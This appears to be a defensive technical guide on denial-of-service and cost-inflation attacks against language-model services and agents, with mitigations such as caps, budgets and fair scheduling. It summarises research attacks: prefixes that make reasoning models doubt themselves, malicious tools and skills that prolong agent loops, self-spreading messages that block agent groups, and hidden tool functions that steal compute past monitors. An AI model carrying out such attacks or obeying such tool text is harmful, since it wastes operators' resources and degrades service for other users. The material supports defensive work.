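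Because the experiment stopped answers at 4,096 tokens, it cannot distinguish an answer that would have ended at 5,000 tokens from one that would never have ended. Zhu and colleagues measured more than 7,000 tokens for o3's ordinary answers to competition mathematics, so reaching 4,096 tokens does not by itself show that a reasoning model is failing to end its answer normally.

A higher temperature made answers longer in these tests, the opposite of what Dong and colleagues found for most fine-tuned models. When the end token has by far the highest score, extra randomness makes the model more likely to pick another token and continue the answer. Extra randomness also disrupts attacks that depend on a carefully prepared sequence, so an operator cannot rely on any one temperature to stop both kinds of attack.

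*ThinkTrap* reports its most severe effects on the researchers' own servers. One had four Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti cards, consumer GPUs from 2018, and ran an eight-billion-parameter model with a cap of 32,768 tokens. At ten attack prompts a minute, each prompt kept the server busy for around four minutes, and it ran out of GPU memory after about 80 prompts. On another server with 16 Ascend GPUs, five prompts a minute reduced throughput to as little as 1 per cent of normal. The researchers sent only a limited number of queries to commercial services and did not try to overload them, so these results do not show that a large provider would fail similarly. They notified all the providers in October 2025.

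### Making the model doubt itself

Engorgio tries to keep the end token unlikely across thousands of steps, and a single unexpected token can make the attack fail. Miao and colleagues' Chatter Attack instead searches for a 20-token prefix that makes a reasoning model begin with a short phrase expressing doubt about the task, after which the model keeps questioning its own conclusions.

The search has two further goals. It increases the model's attention to the opening phrase whenever the model later writes a word such as "wait" or "however". The researchers had noticed that this attention faded in failed attacks. The search also raises the uncertainty of every prediction, which makes the end token less likely for the reason given earlier. On R1-7b, the opening phrase alone lengthened answers to the GSM8K problems from 424 tokens to about 8,100. Pursuing all three goals produced an average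 of 13,346 tokens.

Miao and colleagues also derived a minimum for the expected length. Suppose the model begins with the target phrase, M tokens long, with probability r, and the probability of the end token afterwards never exceeds q. With a cap of B tokens, the expected length is at least:

r × (M + (1 − (1 − q)^(B − M)) ÷ q)

For a ten-token phrase that appears half the time, with q at 0.01 per cent and a cap of 16,384 tokens, the minimum expected length is about 4,000 tokens. The formula is sound, but it assumes that the end token's probability stays below q in every text the model might write after the phrase. Nobody can check that for a real model, so the experiments are better evidence that the attack works.

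The main version needs the model's weights. Another version searches through queries alone, but it appears to use the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens, which some services do not disclose. Both versions ran under a cap of 16,384 tokens, with these results on GSM8K:

| Model | Ordinary answer | Attack with the weights | Attack through queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7b | 424 | 13,346 | 7,847 |
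| QwQ-32B | 991 | 3,298 | 3,150 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 253 | 1,980 | 1,183 |

The paper's headline result, a 31.5-fold increase on R1-7b, depends on the high cap. Under the example service's cap of 4,000 tokens, an answer that normally takes 424 tokens could become at most 9.4 times as long.

The longer answers were often useless. R1-7b's accuracy on MATH-500, a harder set of problems, fell from 92.5 to 16.4 per cent, mainly because answers hit the cap before reaching a result. In the paper's example, the question is how much a babysitter earned in 50 minutes, but the model treats the meaningless prefix as the name of a cipher and uses all 16,384 tokens guessing what it means. This answer is hard to place in either of the survey's categories. It has left the task, so it is not ordinary overthinking, but it does not repeat itself word for word.

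The effect on other users was small when the server had memory to spare. Miao and colleagues ran R1-7b on a single Nvidia A800 with vLLM and made a tenth of the requests malicious. The number of requests in progress rose from about 2 to 17, but they filled only 17 per cent of the cache. The average wait for a first token rose from 22 to 40 milliseconds, too little to notice, and generation speed fell by about a quarter. The server became severely congested only when attacks made up a much larger share of the traffic.

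### Results on commercial services and on models of 2026

A prompt prepared on one model often works poorly on another. *ThinkTrap* tested prompts made for a small Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned. Other Llama models gave answers shorter than 800 tokens. The prompts worked much better on models from different families that had been fine-tuned on the same DeepSeek data, where the answers often reached the 4,096-token limit. This suggests that models acquire the weakness during fine-tuning, and that prompts may become less effective when an operator fine-tunes a model on different data.

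Miao and colleagues prepared prefixes on open models, then sent them to o3 and to DeepSeek-R1's commercial service. They ran the query-based version directly on the service for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in 2026. The table compares their results with Zhu and colleagues' results on o3. All lengths are average token counts.

| Commercial model | Task | Attack | Ordinary answer | Under attack | Increase |
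|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | HumanEval | ExtendAttack | 757 | 1,928 | 2.5 times |
| o3 | GSM8K | Chatter prefix from gpt-oss-20b | 363 | 798 | 2.2 times |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GSM8K | Chatter prefix from R1-7b | 854 | 1,060 | 1.2 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GSM8K | Chatter search on the service | 240 | 2,860 | 11.9 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Chatter search on the service | 5,980 | 15,316 | 2.6 times |
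| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | Chatter search on the service | 3,267 | 10,577 | 3.2 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GDPval | Chatter search on the service | 1,888 | 5,703 | 3.0 times |

The increase on DeepSeek-R1 is weak evidence because it is so small that the margins of error of the two averages overlap. The results on DeepSeek-V4-Pro are the clearest evidence that attacks on single answers still work on large, recent models. The tests on that model included computer tasks in a terminal (Terminal-Bench), expert-level academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) and realistic office work (GDPval), so the effect is not limited to school mathematics. The multiplier was largest on the easiest task, as in Zhu and colleagues' tests, but answers to the harder tasks grew by more tokens.

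Kumar and colleagues have updated their paper to cover newer models, and report that these use up to 2.3 times as many reasoning tokens as earlier generations. They conclude that newer models are more vulnerable to OverThink. But a model that reasons longer uses more compute even without an attack, so part of this increase comes from more thorough answers.

The published tests of the other prompt attacks, Engorgio, ExtendAttack and ThinkTrap, cover only models from 2025 or earlier, and most of the figures come from the researchers who designed the attacks. When rival researchers repeated the tests, the increases were usually smaller. The results are hard to compare partly because each group chooses its own models, caps and tasks. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (2025) proposes a common benchmark (see "Testing that the limits hold").

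## Runaway tool calls and agent loops

A token cap limits the length of each answer, but an agent can produce hundreds of answers for one task. At each step, the model chooses a tool, such as a web search, a database or a command line, and provides its inputs. The agent program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation, and calls the model again with the longer text. The loop ends when the model answers without calling a tool, so anyone who can influence the tool results can prolong it.

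### How the cost builds up

With a cap of M tokens per answer, an agent that makes n calls can write up to n × M tokens. It usually reads far more than it writes, because the program sends the whole conversation with every call. If the conversation starts at S tokens and each call adds A tokens, the total is:

tokens read = n × S + A × n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

The second part grows with the square of the number of calls. Suppose an agent starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions, and each call adds a 200-token answer and an 800-token tool result. Each answer uses only a twentieth of the example 4,000-token cap.

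| Calls | Read in the last call | Read in total | Written in total | Cost at the example prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11,000 | 65,000 | 2,000 | $0.04 |
| 50 | 51,000 | 1,325,000 | 10,000 | $0.68 |
| 100 | 101,000 | 5,150,000 | 20,000 | $2.61 |

Doubling the number of calls from 50 to 100 makes the task almost four times as expensive. The example chat service would stop this agent after seven calls, because the conversation would then exceed its maximum input of 8,000 tokens. A service for agents needs a much higher maximum, so it lacks that protection.

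The growth slows once the conversation fills the context window. Agent programs then usually compact the conversation by replacing older text with a summary. Caching also helps, since an engine can reuse the key-value cache for the unchanged beginning of a conversation, and many providers charge less for the cached tokens.

### Tools that prolong the task

*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls only a tool server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The attacker cannot change the model, the agent program or the user's question. When the agent calls the tool, the server withholds the result for several rounds and requires the agent to send long filler text in each one. It then returns the correct result.

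The researchers tested six models on 464 tasks from two collections, with a cap of 16,384 tokens per answer. Without the attack, the average task took between 87 and 1,298 output tokens, depending on the model and collection. Under attack, it took between about 57,000 and 90,000. The largest increase was 658-fold, on Mistral Large, partly because that model averaged only 87 tokens without the attack. Between 76 and 96 per cent of the attacked tasks ran long and still ended with a correct answer, so most users would have had no reason to complain.

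The attacked tasks filled 35 to 74 per cent of the key-value cache, compared with less than 1 per cent normally. Ordinary work on the same server ran at about half its usual speed. The test ran 25 queries at a time on eight powerful GPUs, a heavier load than one attacker with one tool would normally cause.

Monitors that looked for unsafe or suspicious behaviour flagged fewer than 3 per cent of the attacks, since each call looked like a required step. Zhou and colleagues also tried a token budget and a limit on tool calls for each session. The attack still worked on most models by using as much of the allowance as it could, but these caps limited the cost, which is the main reason an operator sets a budget.

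All these tests ran in a simulator, on tasks that needed only one tool. *Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar attack on a working installation of OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to tools, stored memory, schedules and messaging services. The attacker publishes a skill, a package of written instructions and scripts that users install to teach an agent a new task. The malicious skill makes the agent complete a false verification procedure before it gets the data it needs.

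The result was different for OpenClaw agents, which can write and run their own scripts. DeepSeek V4 Flash soon generated the filler with a script instead of writing it out, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did the same after writing some of it directly. Gemini never wrote more than 1,273 tokens in total. Most of the extra cost came from input, because each round sent the instructions and the growing history through the model again.

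| Model | Input tokens, normal request | Input tokens, strongest attack | Increase | Cost, normal and attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 218,697 | 16.4 times | $0.02 and $0.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 154,844 | 2.9 times | $0.008 and $0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 310,394 | 5.1 times | $0.19 and $1.01 |

The costs are upper limits because Dong, Lu and colleagues priced all input at the full rate, although more than 90 per cent of it in the attacked runs came from the providers' caches. If a cached token costs a tenth as much as a new one, the increase in Claude's input cost falls from about fivefold to threefold. Gemini's stays at 16-fold because its cached and new input grew by the same factor. In Claude's run, the conversation became so long that OpenClaw compacted it, and the agent never returned the expected result.

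Clawdrain's much smaller multipliers are a better guide to what an operator of a real agent might see, although they come from only three models and one program. An agent that cannot run scripts would probably behave more like the simulated agents.

### Messages that block a group of agents

When agents work together by sending each other messages, a loop can spread between them. *CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a message that makes an agent repeat it endlessly and pass it on to every agent it can reach. The attacker only has to get this message to one agent, because the others receive it from an agent whose messages they normally act on.

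The researchers built groups of three, five and ten agents with two open-source frameworks, AutoGen and Camel, and ran each configuration ten times. They counted an agent as blocked when it kept repeating the message instead of working. In groups of ten, the attack, CORBA, blocked between 30 and 92 per cent of the agents, depending on the model and framework. It did not always block more agents than a plain instruction to repeat the last action and tell others to do the same. With GPT-3.5 Turbo in groups of five on AutoGen, the plain instruction blocked 74 per cent of the agents and CORBA blocked 22 per cent.

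CORBA spread fastest when the agents were connected in a star, where all messages pass through one central agent. It peaked there after about four turns, blocking at least 92 per cent of the agents with every model tested. A monitoring model that rated the agents' messages for danger intercepted fewer than a quarter of the attacks, since a request to repeat a message contains nothing violent or obscene. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may resist the message better.

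### Another person's work inside the task

*LeechHijack* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) describes an attack that steals computation and tries to keep total resource use normal. The attacker publishes a useful tool and runs a server that the tool can contact. The tool works as advertised until a trigger, such as a certain number of uses, activates its hidden function. It then returns an unrelated assignment with its output, and the agent solves the assignment as if it were part of the user's task. When the agent next calls the tool, the tool sends the solution to the attacker and gives the agent the result it originally needed.

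The researchers used exam questions as the stolen work and tested four models from 2024 and 2025. With DeepSeek-V3.1, agents completed the attacker's assignment correctly in 77 per cent of cases on average. In a narrower test on one framework, the rates for the other models were between 44 and 76 per cent. An assignment used about 19 per cent as many tokens as a normal task, largely because the agent had to reread its conversation to do the extra work. Agents took only 3 per cent longer on average.

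A cap of 20 tool calls per task, applied in all these tests, did not prevent the attack. Token use varies so much among legitimate tasks that one extra assignment stayed within the normal range for every type of tool. With browser tools, an attacker could add up to eight extra assignments in a row before the total token use stood out.

Two scanners that examine a tool's code or description also missed the hidden function. A model that read the full log afterwards caught up to 96 per cent of the attacks on a simple agent, but only about 39 per cent on a system of several cooperating agents. When asked to look for any departure from the user's task, it found almost every attack but also flagged about 80 per cent of the honest runs.

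### Loops and jobs without an end

Agents can also keep working after people have forgotten about them. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave OpenClaw agents email and chat accounts, stored memory and command-line access on isolated virtual machines. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them fail. According to *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey that discusses the study, someone who did not own the agents trapped two of them in a circular conversation that lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

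At the example prices, 60,000 tokens cost at most 9 cents, so a spending alert would probably have missed this loop. An attacker also got an agent to start a background job that kept checking for something, with no clear stopping condition. Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey that such a process can keep using processor time and memory after the conversation that started it ends. Token limits don't apply to it unless it calls the model. An agent with access to a command line can also start a miner (see "Keeping cryptominers off the GPUs").

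Two ordinary OpenClaw features can run up a bill in the same way. By default, a "heartbeat" calls the model every 30 minutes to go through a checklist, and users can schedule other jobs for set times. If each heartbeat uses 20,000 input tokens, an idle agent uses 960,000 a day, which costs about $14 a month at the example prices. A malicious skill attached to such a schedule would add its extra cost to every run. Neither study measured this risk. Dong, Lu and colleagues switched schedules off to limit their own bill, and in Shapira and colleagues' experiment, software faults often kept scheduled jobs from starting.

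### Limits for the whole task

The limits have to be enforced by the program that runs the agent or the gateway between the agent and the model. Written instructions such as "use no more than 40 steps" are a weak substitute, partly because an agent may be able to change them. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could edit every file in their workspace, including their operating instructions.

The most useful limit is a budget in money for the whole task, covering input, output and any helpers the agent starts. Before each call, the program adds the cost of the input to the cost of the longest answer the cap allows, and refuses the call if the total exceeds what remains. A budget of 50 cents would allow the agent in the worked example 42 calls. The budget would limit the damage from a malicious tool or skill however it divided the work among calls. It would not stop LeechHijack, whose extra work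 fits easily within a legitimate task's budget.

A budget can also stop a long, legitimate task just before it finishes, leaving the user with nothing to show after paying for nearly all of it. Doubling the budget in the example to $1 allows only 61 calls, not twice as many (84), because later calls cost more. Shortening tool results or compacting the conversation early is cheaper. The program can also stop making new tool calls at 40 cents and use the last 10 cents to save the work and report what remains, so the user can decide whether to pay for more.

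A limit on the number of steps ends loops that use too little to reach the budget. If two agents exchange short messages, the program should count messages across the whole conversation, since each reply may otherwise start a new task with a new allowance. Slow loops like the nine-day conversation also need a deadline. A step limit does little against steps that each use many tokens. To match their attack's budget, Zhou and colleagues gave a rival method six tool calls, and six answers of the maximum length total 98,304 tokens. Legitimate work can also need many small steps. An agent that corrects 60 files one at a time would fail under a limit of 40 steps, so coding tasks need a higher limit than customer service.

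Nested calls multiply the steps. If an agent can start three helpers, and each helper can start three more, the task involves 13 agents, which can make 520 calls at 40 steps each. One more level brings the total to 40 agents and 1,600 calls. Limiting the depth to one level of helpers keeps the total at four agents and 160 calls, as long as the program also limits how many helpers each agent can start. This limit mostly affects large research tasks that divide naturally into topics and then into sources. The agent can still do those parts in sequence, but the user waits longer.

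The program can also count calls that repeat the same tool, inputs and result. Stopping after the third repetition catches an agent that keeps retrying a broken command, and a similar count of messages between agents should catch the copies that CORBA spreads. This check misses the false verification procedures in the tool attacks because their inputs change at each step. An agent doing legitimate work can trigger it by asking every minute whether a long build has finished. A tool that waits for the build and returns once prevents this false alarm and avoids reprocessing the conversation every minute.

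Every background process needs an owner and an end condition when the agent starts it. A reasonable default is to end the process with the task, or after an hour if the task is still running. The program should list all background processes and make scheduled jobs expire after, say, 30 days unless the user renews them. This would have ended the job that kept checking for something, but it could also stop an overnight download or a web server that a developer still needs. Users should therefore be able to extend the deadline, but the agent should not be able to extend it by itself. The deadline also has to apply to any processes that the first one starts (see "Enforcing limits from outside the process, and restarting after a kill").

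To defend against stolen computation, the operator has to control which tools the agent can use and what those tools can reach. A calculator that runs on the operator's machine doesn't need internet access, and without that access LeechHijack could not fetch an assignment or send back the solution. This protection does not work for a tool that runs on its publisher's server or needs the internet. The operator can approve a particular version of such a tool and review its logs, but a publisher who runs the server can change the tool's behaviour after the approval.

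## Ending a generation: token caps, deadlines and loop detection

A task budget stops an agent between calls to the model. Once a call has begun, the answer continues until the model produces its end token or the serving system ends it. The system can end it at a token limit or a deadline, when the user disconnects, or when the text starts to repeat. Operators usually add a token cap first because it works on every answer, whatever its content, and takes almost no computation.

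### The token cap

After each decoding step, the engine updates each answer's token count. When the count reaches the cap, the engine removes the answer from the batch, frees its part of the cache and records why it ended. In OpenAI's format, which vLLM follows, the response's finish reason is then "length" rather than "stop". The user sees text that breaks off, often mid-sentence. A program that expects structured data may receive an unclosed bracket, so it should check the finish reason before parsing the answer.

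If a request sets no token cap, the limit depends on the engine. vLLM's *sampling params* reference page lists a default of 16 tokens, but this applies to programs that use vLLM as a Python library. On vLLM's web server, a chat request without a cap can fill the rest of the context window after the prompt, which would take up to 44 minutes on the example server.

Ollama and llama.cpp set no token cap by default (the value is −1). Since 2025, llama.cpp's server has normally ended an answer when the context window is full. Earlier versions discarded old text and continued, and an option restores that behaviour. Ollama also discards old text by default, although its 2025 versions ended an answer after ten times the context length. At a context of 4,096 tokens and 50 tokens a second, that takes almost 14 minutes, during which an Ollama server with default settings doesn't answer anyone else using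 the same model. These defaults change between releases, so it is safer to set a cap explicitly.

The request also has to set the cap using the parameter name the engine expects. In the forum thread *Output truncated without reason*, a user wrote `max_token` in a request, and a reply pointed out that vLLM's option is `max_tokens`. A gateway that writes the cap into every request avoids such mistakes.

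A cap limits only a single request, so an attacker can send the same prompt again as soon as the first answer ends. Honest users can also send another request, and a "continue" button makes the cap less inconvenient for them. At the example prices, an uninterrupted 6,000-token answer to a 500-token question costs 0.93 cents. If the cap stops the answer at 4,000 tokens and the user continues, the total rises to 1.15 cents because the model has to read the question and the first part again. In return, the service generates the rest only if someone still wants it.

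### A separate cap for reasoning

A reasoning budget limits the hidden reasoning separately, so that a model cannot spend its whole token cap before it starts the answer.

vLLM's *thinking budget state* describes a component that tracks the reasoning section and forces its closing marker when the model exceeds the budget. The model then has to answer from whatever reasoning it has completed. According to vLLM, the operator can also have the engine insert a short transition phrase before the marker. With a token cap of 4,000 and a reasoning budget of 2,500, almost 1,500 tokens remain for the answer.

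When a service limits a model's reasoning, the user still gets a complete answer, but it may be wrong. If the model reaches the limit halfway through a calculation, it may state a conclusion as confidently as if it had finished. The answer doesn't look cut off, so the service should tell the user that it shortened the reasoning.

Some models also accept a request for less reasoning effort. NVIDIA's *Thinking Budget Control (Thinking-Token Limiter)* calls this setting advisory because it encourages shorter reasoning but doesn't cap the number of tokens. It may reduce the average bill, but a prompt designed to prolong reasoning can still do so. NVIDIA also has a hard budget, and if a request contains two budgets, the smaller one applies. A gateway can apply the same rule to the operator's and sender's budgets, so that senders can lower the limit but not raise it.

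According to NVIDIA, the limiter counts only the tokens in the reasoning section. If an attack makes the model continue expressing self-doubt in the visible answer, the reasoning budget no longer applies and the token cap has to stop generation.

Reasoning budgets have also failed silently. In *thinking_token_budget silently ignored when passed via extra_args in vLLM 0.18.0*, a forum user describes an ordinary job that looped in hidden reasoning until its tokens ran out. The user had set a budget through a field for extra settings, and that version accepted the budget but did not enforce it. Neoteric's blog post *your vllm thinking budget was doing nothing with mtp on* describes a second failure, this time with speculative decoding, in which the engine guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks them together. In a bug report from April 2026, vLLM 0.19.0 ended the reasoning correctly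 at 50 tokens, but the same request produced hundreds of tokens with speculative decoding on. According to the post, version 0.21.0 fixed the problem. An operator can catch such faults by sending a hard question with a very small budget after each upgrade.

### Deadlines

The gateway enforces the example deadline of three minutes by starting a timer when the request arrives. If the timer runs out, the gateway cancels the request, and the engine drops the answer and frees its memory.

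The gateway has to enforce the deadline because vLLM's request settings limit tokens but not time. llama.cpp's server has an optional time limit, but it starts at the first token, so it doesn't count time in the queue. It also takes effect only after the model has written a line break, so it can't stop a loop that never starts a new line. Web server timeouts are often no substitute, because many measure only the gap between two pieces of data, and a streamed answer that delivers one token every few seconds never triggers them.

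A deadline ends requests that wait too long in the queue, run on an overloaded GPU or get stuck in an engine that has stopped responding. It adds little protection against an attacker on a quiet server, where a capped answer finishes in 80 seconds anyway.

If the service streams its answers, the user keeps the text that arrived before the deadline. Otherwise, the user waits three minutes and receives only an error, even if the model had written 3,900 tokens. The gateway can avoid this by streaming from the engine, storing the text, and returning the unfinished answer with a note when the deadline passes.

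### When the user disconnects

If a user closes the page or presses a stop button, nobody will read any further text the engine generates. vLLM, Ollama and llama.cpp can stop generating when they detect a closed connection. If there is a gateway in between, the engine is connected only to the gateway, so the gateway has to close that connection too.

Cancellation matters most for programs that retry. Suppose a customer's script gives up after 30 seconds and resends a request that takes 80 seconds to answer. Without cancellation, two or three copies of the same answer are always being generated. Cancellation reduces this to one, but the script won't get its answer until its owner lengthens the timeout or uses streaming.

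Cancelling generation when the client disconnects does not stop an attacker who stays connected. If the quota counts only finished answers, an attacker can also avoid it by disconnecting just before the end, so the gateway has to count every token generated up to the cancellation. Background jobs have no connection to monitor and need a deadline instead. For people on phones, the gateway can wait ten seconds before cancelling, in case the signal returns. At 50 tokens a second, this wastes at most 500 tokens.

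### Detecting repeated text

An answer that repeats itself is rarely useful, so the system can end it long before the cap. vLLM has an optional detector for such repetition. The request sets the minimum and maximum pattern length in tokens and the number of times a pattern must occur before the engine ends the answer.

With a minimum pattern length of 20 tokens, a maximum of 60 and a repetition count of four, the detector would stop a repeating 45-token passage after 180 tokens. It would also catch shorter loops, because 20 copies of one token form a 20-token pattern. A single repeated token would run for 80 tokens and a three-token phrase for 84, compared with 4,000 under the cap alone. A lower minimum would react faster but could cut off a legitimate row of dashes or zeros. Even these settings would cut off a requested file with 200 identical empty rows.

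The detector is off unless a request enables it, so the gateway should enable it on every request. The gateway should also reject settings that encourage loops. vLLM has three penalties that can make the model less likely to reuse tokens, but values below their neutral points make repetition more likely. Above those points, the penalties may prevent some loops, but they also discourage necessary repetition, such as reusing variable names in a program.

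Exact comparison misses a loop in which one detail changes each time. *Breaking the Loop* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports many such cases. In one, Llama 2 responded to a string of unrelated words by explaining over and over how to create a database table, changing only the table's name. The researchers' search for eight-token prompts that cause a loop took 272 attempts on average across eight models. It took about 1,137 attempts for GPT-4o, for which random guessing found no such prompt in 5,000.

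### Detecting a loop from the model's activity

To catch loops with small variations, Yu and colleagues built RecurrentDetector, which examines the model's internal activity instead of its text. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of artificial neurons, and each neuron is either active or inactive for a given token. The detector compares the pattern of active neurons for one token with the patterns for other tokens in the answer and records the highest match. This averaged about 85 per cent in normal text and rose above 95 per cent in loops.

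The detector starts after 400 tokens, so short answers are unaffected. From then on, it passes the recorded matches to a small neural network that estimates whether the model is looping. If the network predicts a loop, the system ends the answer.

In tests on six open models, RecurrentDetector was right in 95.2 per cent of cases, wrongly flagged 2.6 per cent of normal answers and took 0.36 milliseconds per check. The accuracy figure makes it look better at finding loops than it is, because most of the test answers were normal. The detector found 83 per cent of loops on average, but only 60 per cent on the smaller Llama 2 model and 50 per cent on the larger one. Each model's detection rate is based on about 40 loops at most, because only a fifth of its 200 looping prompts were available for testing.

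The false alarms would matter more in daily use. The example service handles 10,000 questions a day. In ShareGPT, the collection of real conversations that Yu and colleagues used, about 22 per cent of answers exceed 400 tokens. If the detector wrongly ended 2.6 per cent of those, it would interrupt about 57 legitimate answers a day. Ending a loop at 400 tokens instead of 4,000 saves about half a cent, so stopping ten loops a day would save roughly 5 cents. On a service with a moderate cap, that saving doesn't justify the interruptions. The detector is easier to justify where answers can run to 65,000 tokens, or if the operator uses it only to raise an alert.

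RecurrentDetector also needs access to the model's neurons, so an operator can't use it on models accessed through another company's API. It could slow down a busy server too, since checking 32 answers one after another would add about 11.5 milliseconds to a 20-millisecond decoding step.

### Quotas and fair scheduling

A per-user quota covers a case that all these limits miss, where a user requests many answers that each stay within the rules. The gateway adds up each user's tokens and refuses further requests with HTTP 429 (too many requests) once the user reaches the quota. But the example quota of $0.25 a day still allows one account to occupy a place in the batch for 55 minutes, possibly at the busiest time. The scheduler, rather than the quota, decides whose requests run first.

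vLLM serves requests in order of arrival by default, so a user who sends 50 at once gets ahead of everyone who arrives a second later. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) proposed the Virtual Token Counter, which keeps a running total of each user's token use. When a place becomes free, the scheduler admits the oldest request from the user with the lowest total. It counts the prompt immediately and the answer as the engine produces it, so it does not need to know the answer's length in advance.

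On the example service, an output token counts three times as much as an input token. A typical 500-token question with a 500-token answer adds 2,000 units to a user's total, while an attacker's 50-token prompt with a 4,000-token answer adds 12,050. Another user could ask about six ordinary questions for each of the attacker's long answers before the scheduler gave the attacker priority again.

When a user returns after a break, the scheduler raises their total to at least the lowest total among waiting users, so time away does not build up priority. Without this step, an attacker could leave an account idle for a week and then monopolise the server for hours.

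Sheng and colleagues tested the Virtual Token Counter on ten minutes of traffic based on records from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models. They treated the requests to each of 27 models as coming from one user. The table compares the method with serving requests in order of arrival and with fixed limits on requests.

| Method | Tokens processed per second | Largest difference in service between users |
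|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 777 | 760 |
| Virtual Token Counter | 779 | 368 |
| 5 requests a minute per user | 340 | 144 |
| 20 requests a minute per user | 694 | 447 |
| 30 requests a minute per user | 747 | 694 |

The strictest request limit gave the most equal service, but only by turning away work the server could have done. Fair scheduling halved the difference in service between users without losing throughput. With fair scheduling, response times rose sharply only for users who asked for more than their share, whereas they rose for everyone when requests were served in order of arrival.

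The method does not interrupt running answers. If an attacker fills all 32 places while the server is quiet, the next user still has to wait for one answer to end, and the token cap determines how long that takes. The scheduler also stops admitting requests when the one it has chosen does not fit in memory, so a large request can still block smaller ones behind it. Wang and colleagues exploited this weakness in vLLM.

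Sheng and colleagues prove that the difference in service between two users who always have requests waiting stays below a fixed amount, however long they compete. On the example server, with 384,000 tokens in a full batch, that amount is worth about $1.15, more than four daily quotas, so the guarantee does little to limit an attack lasting a few minutes. Fair scheduling also divides service by account, so an attacker with 100 accounts gets 100 shares.

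Token counts may also be an incomplete measure of fairness. *Equinox* (2025) finds that equal token counts do not give equal treatment to users who send many short requests and users who send a few long ones. It proposes two counters, one for user experience and one for hardware use. For a small service, a simple token counter is probably enough if each user also has a limit on simultaneous requests.

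### Ranking users by their behaviour

The Virtual Token Counter treats a resource-heavy legitimate request and an attack alike. *PD3F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tries to distinguish them. It keeps a queue and a reputation score for each user and serves the users with the highest scores first.

After each answer, PD3F calculates two figures. One compares the answer's running time, GPU use and length with the average for honest requests. The other measures how closely the request's overall profile, including its memory use and prompt length, resembles that average. If both figures are normal, the user's score rises. If one is abnormal, the score falls slightly, and if both are, the score falls in proportion to the resources used. Users who have waited a long time regain points.

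The score also sets a soft limit on the length of the user's next answers:

soft limit = minimum + (current score ÷ starting score) × (maximum − minimum)

The minimum soft limit is twice the average answer length. On the example service, where answers average 500 tokens and the cap is 4,000, a new user would have a soft limit of 4,000 tokens. A user whose score had fallen by half would have a limit of 2,500, and one with a score of zero would have 1,000.

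Beyond the soft limit, PD3F changes the end token's score to make stopping more likely, and the change grows if the model keeps using the same token. The model can then end the text itself, so the user may see a hurried ending instead of a broken sentence. However, the published formula multiplies the score by a factor, and a factor above 1 lowers a negative score further, making stopping less likely. Adding a positive amount to the score would be safer.

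Zhang and colleagues tested PD3F on six open models against three attacks, usually with ten users sending five requests each. PD3F distinguished attacks from honest requests almost perfectly. In most tests, it completed honest users' requests at more than four times the rate of a server that handled requests in order of arrival, and more than twice the rate of one that took users in turn. Total processing time fell by about half.

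Without an attack, four models finished the same work faster with PD3F than when requests were served in order of arrival, and one was about 5 per cent slower. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model took 67 per cent longer, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that PD3F preserves normal performance.

PD3F can assess a request only after measuring the resources it used, so the first attack from every account runs under the full cap. An attacker with 100 new accounts can therefore get 100 answers under that cap. Someone who often asks for long reports could also lose priority, because a long legitimate answer and a successful attack use similar resources. Using the two figures reduces this risk, but the legitimate requests in the tests were mostly exam questions and short programming tasks, not reports of several thousand words.

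### Saving cost and resisting an attacker

In a 2026 survey, Zhang and colleagues conclude that many methods for shortening answers aim at efficiency on ordinary requests, and that fewer address deliberate attacks. A method that shortens the average answer can still fail on some prompts, and an attacker needs only one of them.

Several methods in the survey seem open to this. Some stop the reasoning once the model is certain enough, but Miao and colleagues' Chatter Attack raises the model's uncertainty, so the stopping rule might never apply. Others allow more tokens for difficult questions, so an attacker can get a larger allowance by making a question look difficult. Others tell the model in its prompt how many tokens it may use. That can shorten ordinary reasoning, but the attacker's text can work against the instruction.

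Some direct evidence comes from the tests of PD3F, which included a method that adjusts computation to a question's difficulty. That method worked on only some models against two of the attacks, and on none against the third. The researchers who ran the comparison were promoting a rival method, but they had no obvious reason to choose this one for being easy to beat.

The survey is more optimistic about defences built into the serving system, and concludes that they effectively mitigate denial-of-service attacks on ordinary language models. That seems too generous. Two of its main examples are PD3F, which several of the same researchers developed, and RecurrentDetector. The main experiments on both used existing attacks or prompts from the researchers' own search, without an attacker who knew about the defence and tried to avoid it. Such an attacker could make the model produce long text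 that never repeats, or keep each answer just inside PD3F's normal range.

Hard token caps, deadlines, quotas and engine-enforced reasoning budgets avoid this problem because they ignore the content of the answer. An attacker can use up each allowance but cannot raise it through the prompt. Operators should therefore set these limits without relying on detectors, and use detectors to reduce waste within them.

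### Leaving room for long answers

Hard limits also apply to honest users, so the operator has to decide how many of their long answers to cut off. According to Yu and colleagues, more than 99.7 per cent of the answers in ShareGPT are shorter than 2,000 tokens. If answers on the example service had similar lengths, a cap of 2,000 would affect at most 30 of the 10,000 answers a day. But ShareGPT predates reasoning models, and one of these, o3, averages more than 7,000 tokens on competition mathematics. The operator should measure answer lengths on the actual service, excluding answers that a cap has already shortened.

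When an account has a daily spending quota, raising the token cap does not raise its largest possible bill. An account with $0.25 a day can buy about 167,000 output tokens, whether it receives them in 41 long answers or 83 shorter ones. However, doubling the cap leaves fewer slots for simultaneous requests, and one answer can hold a slot for longer.

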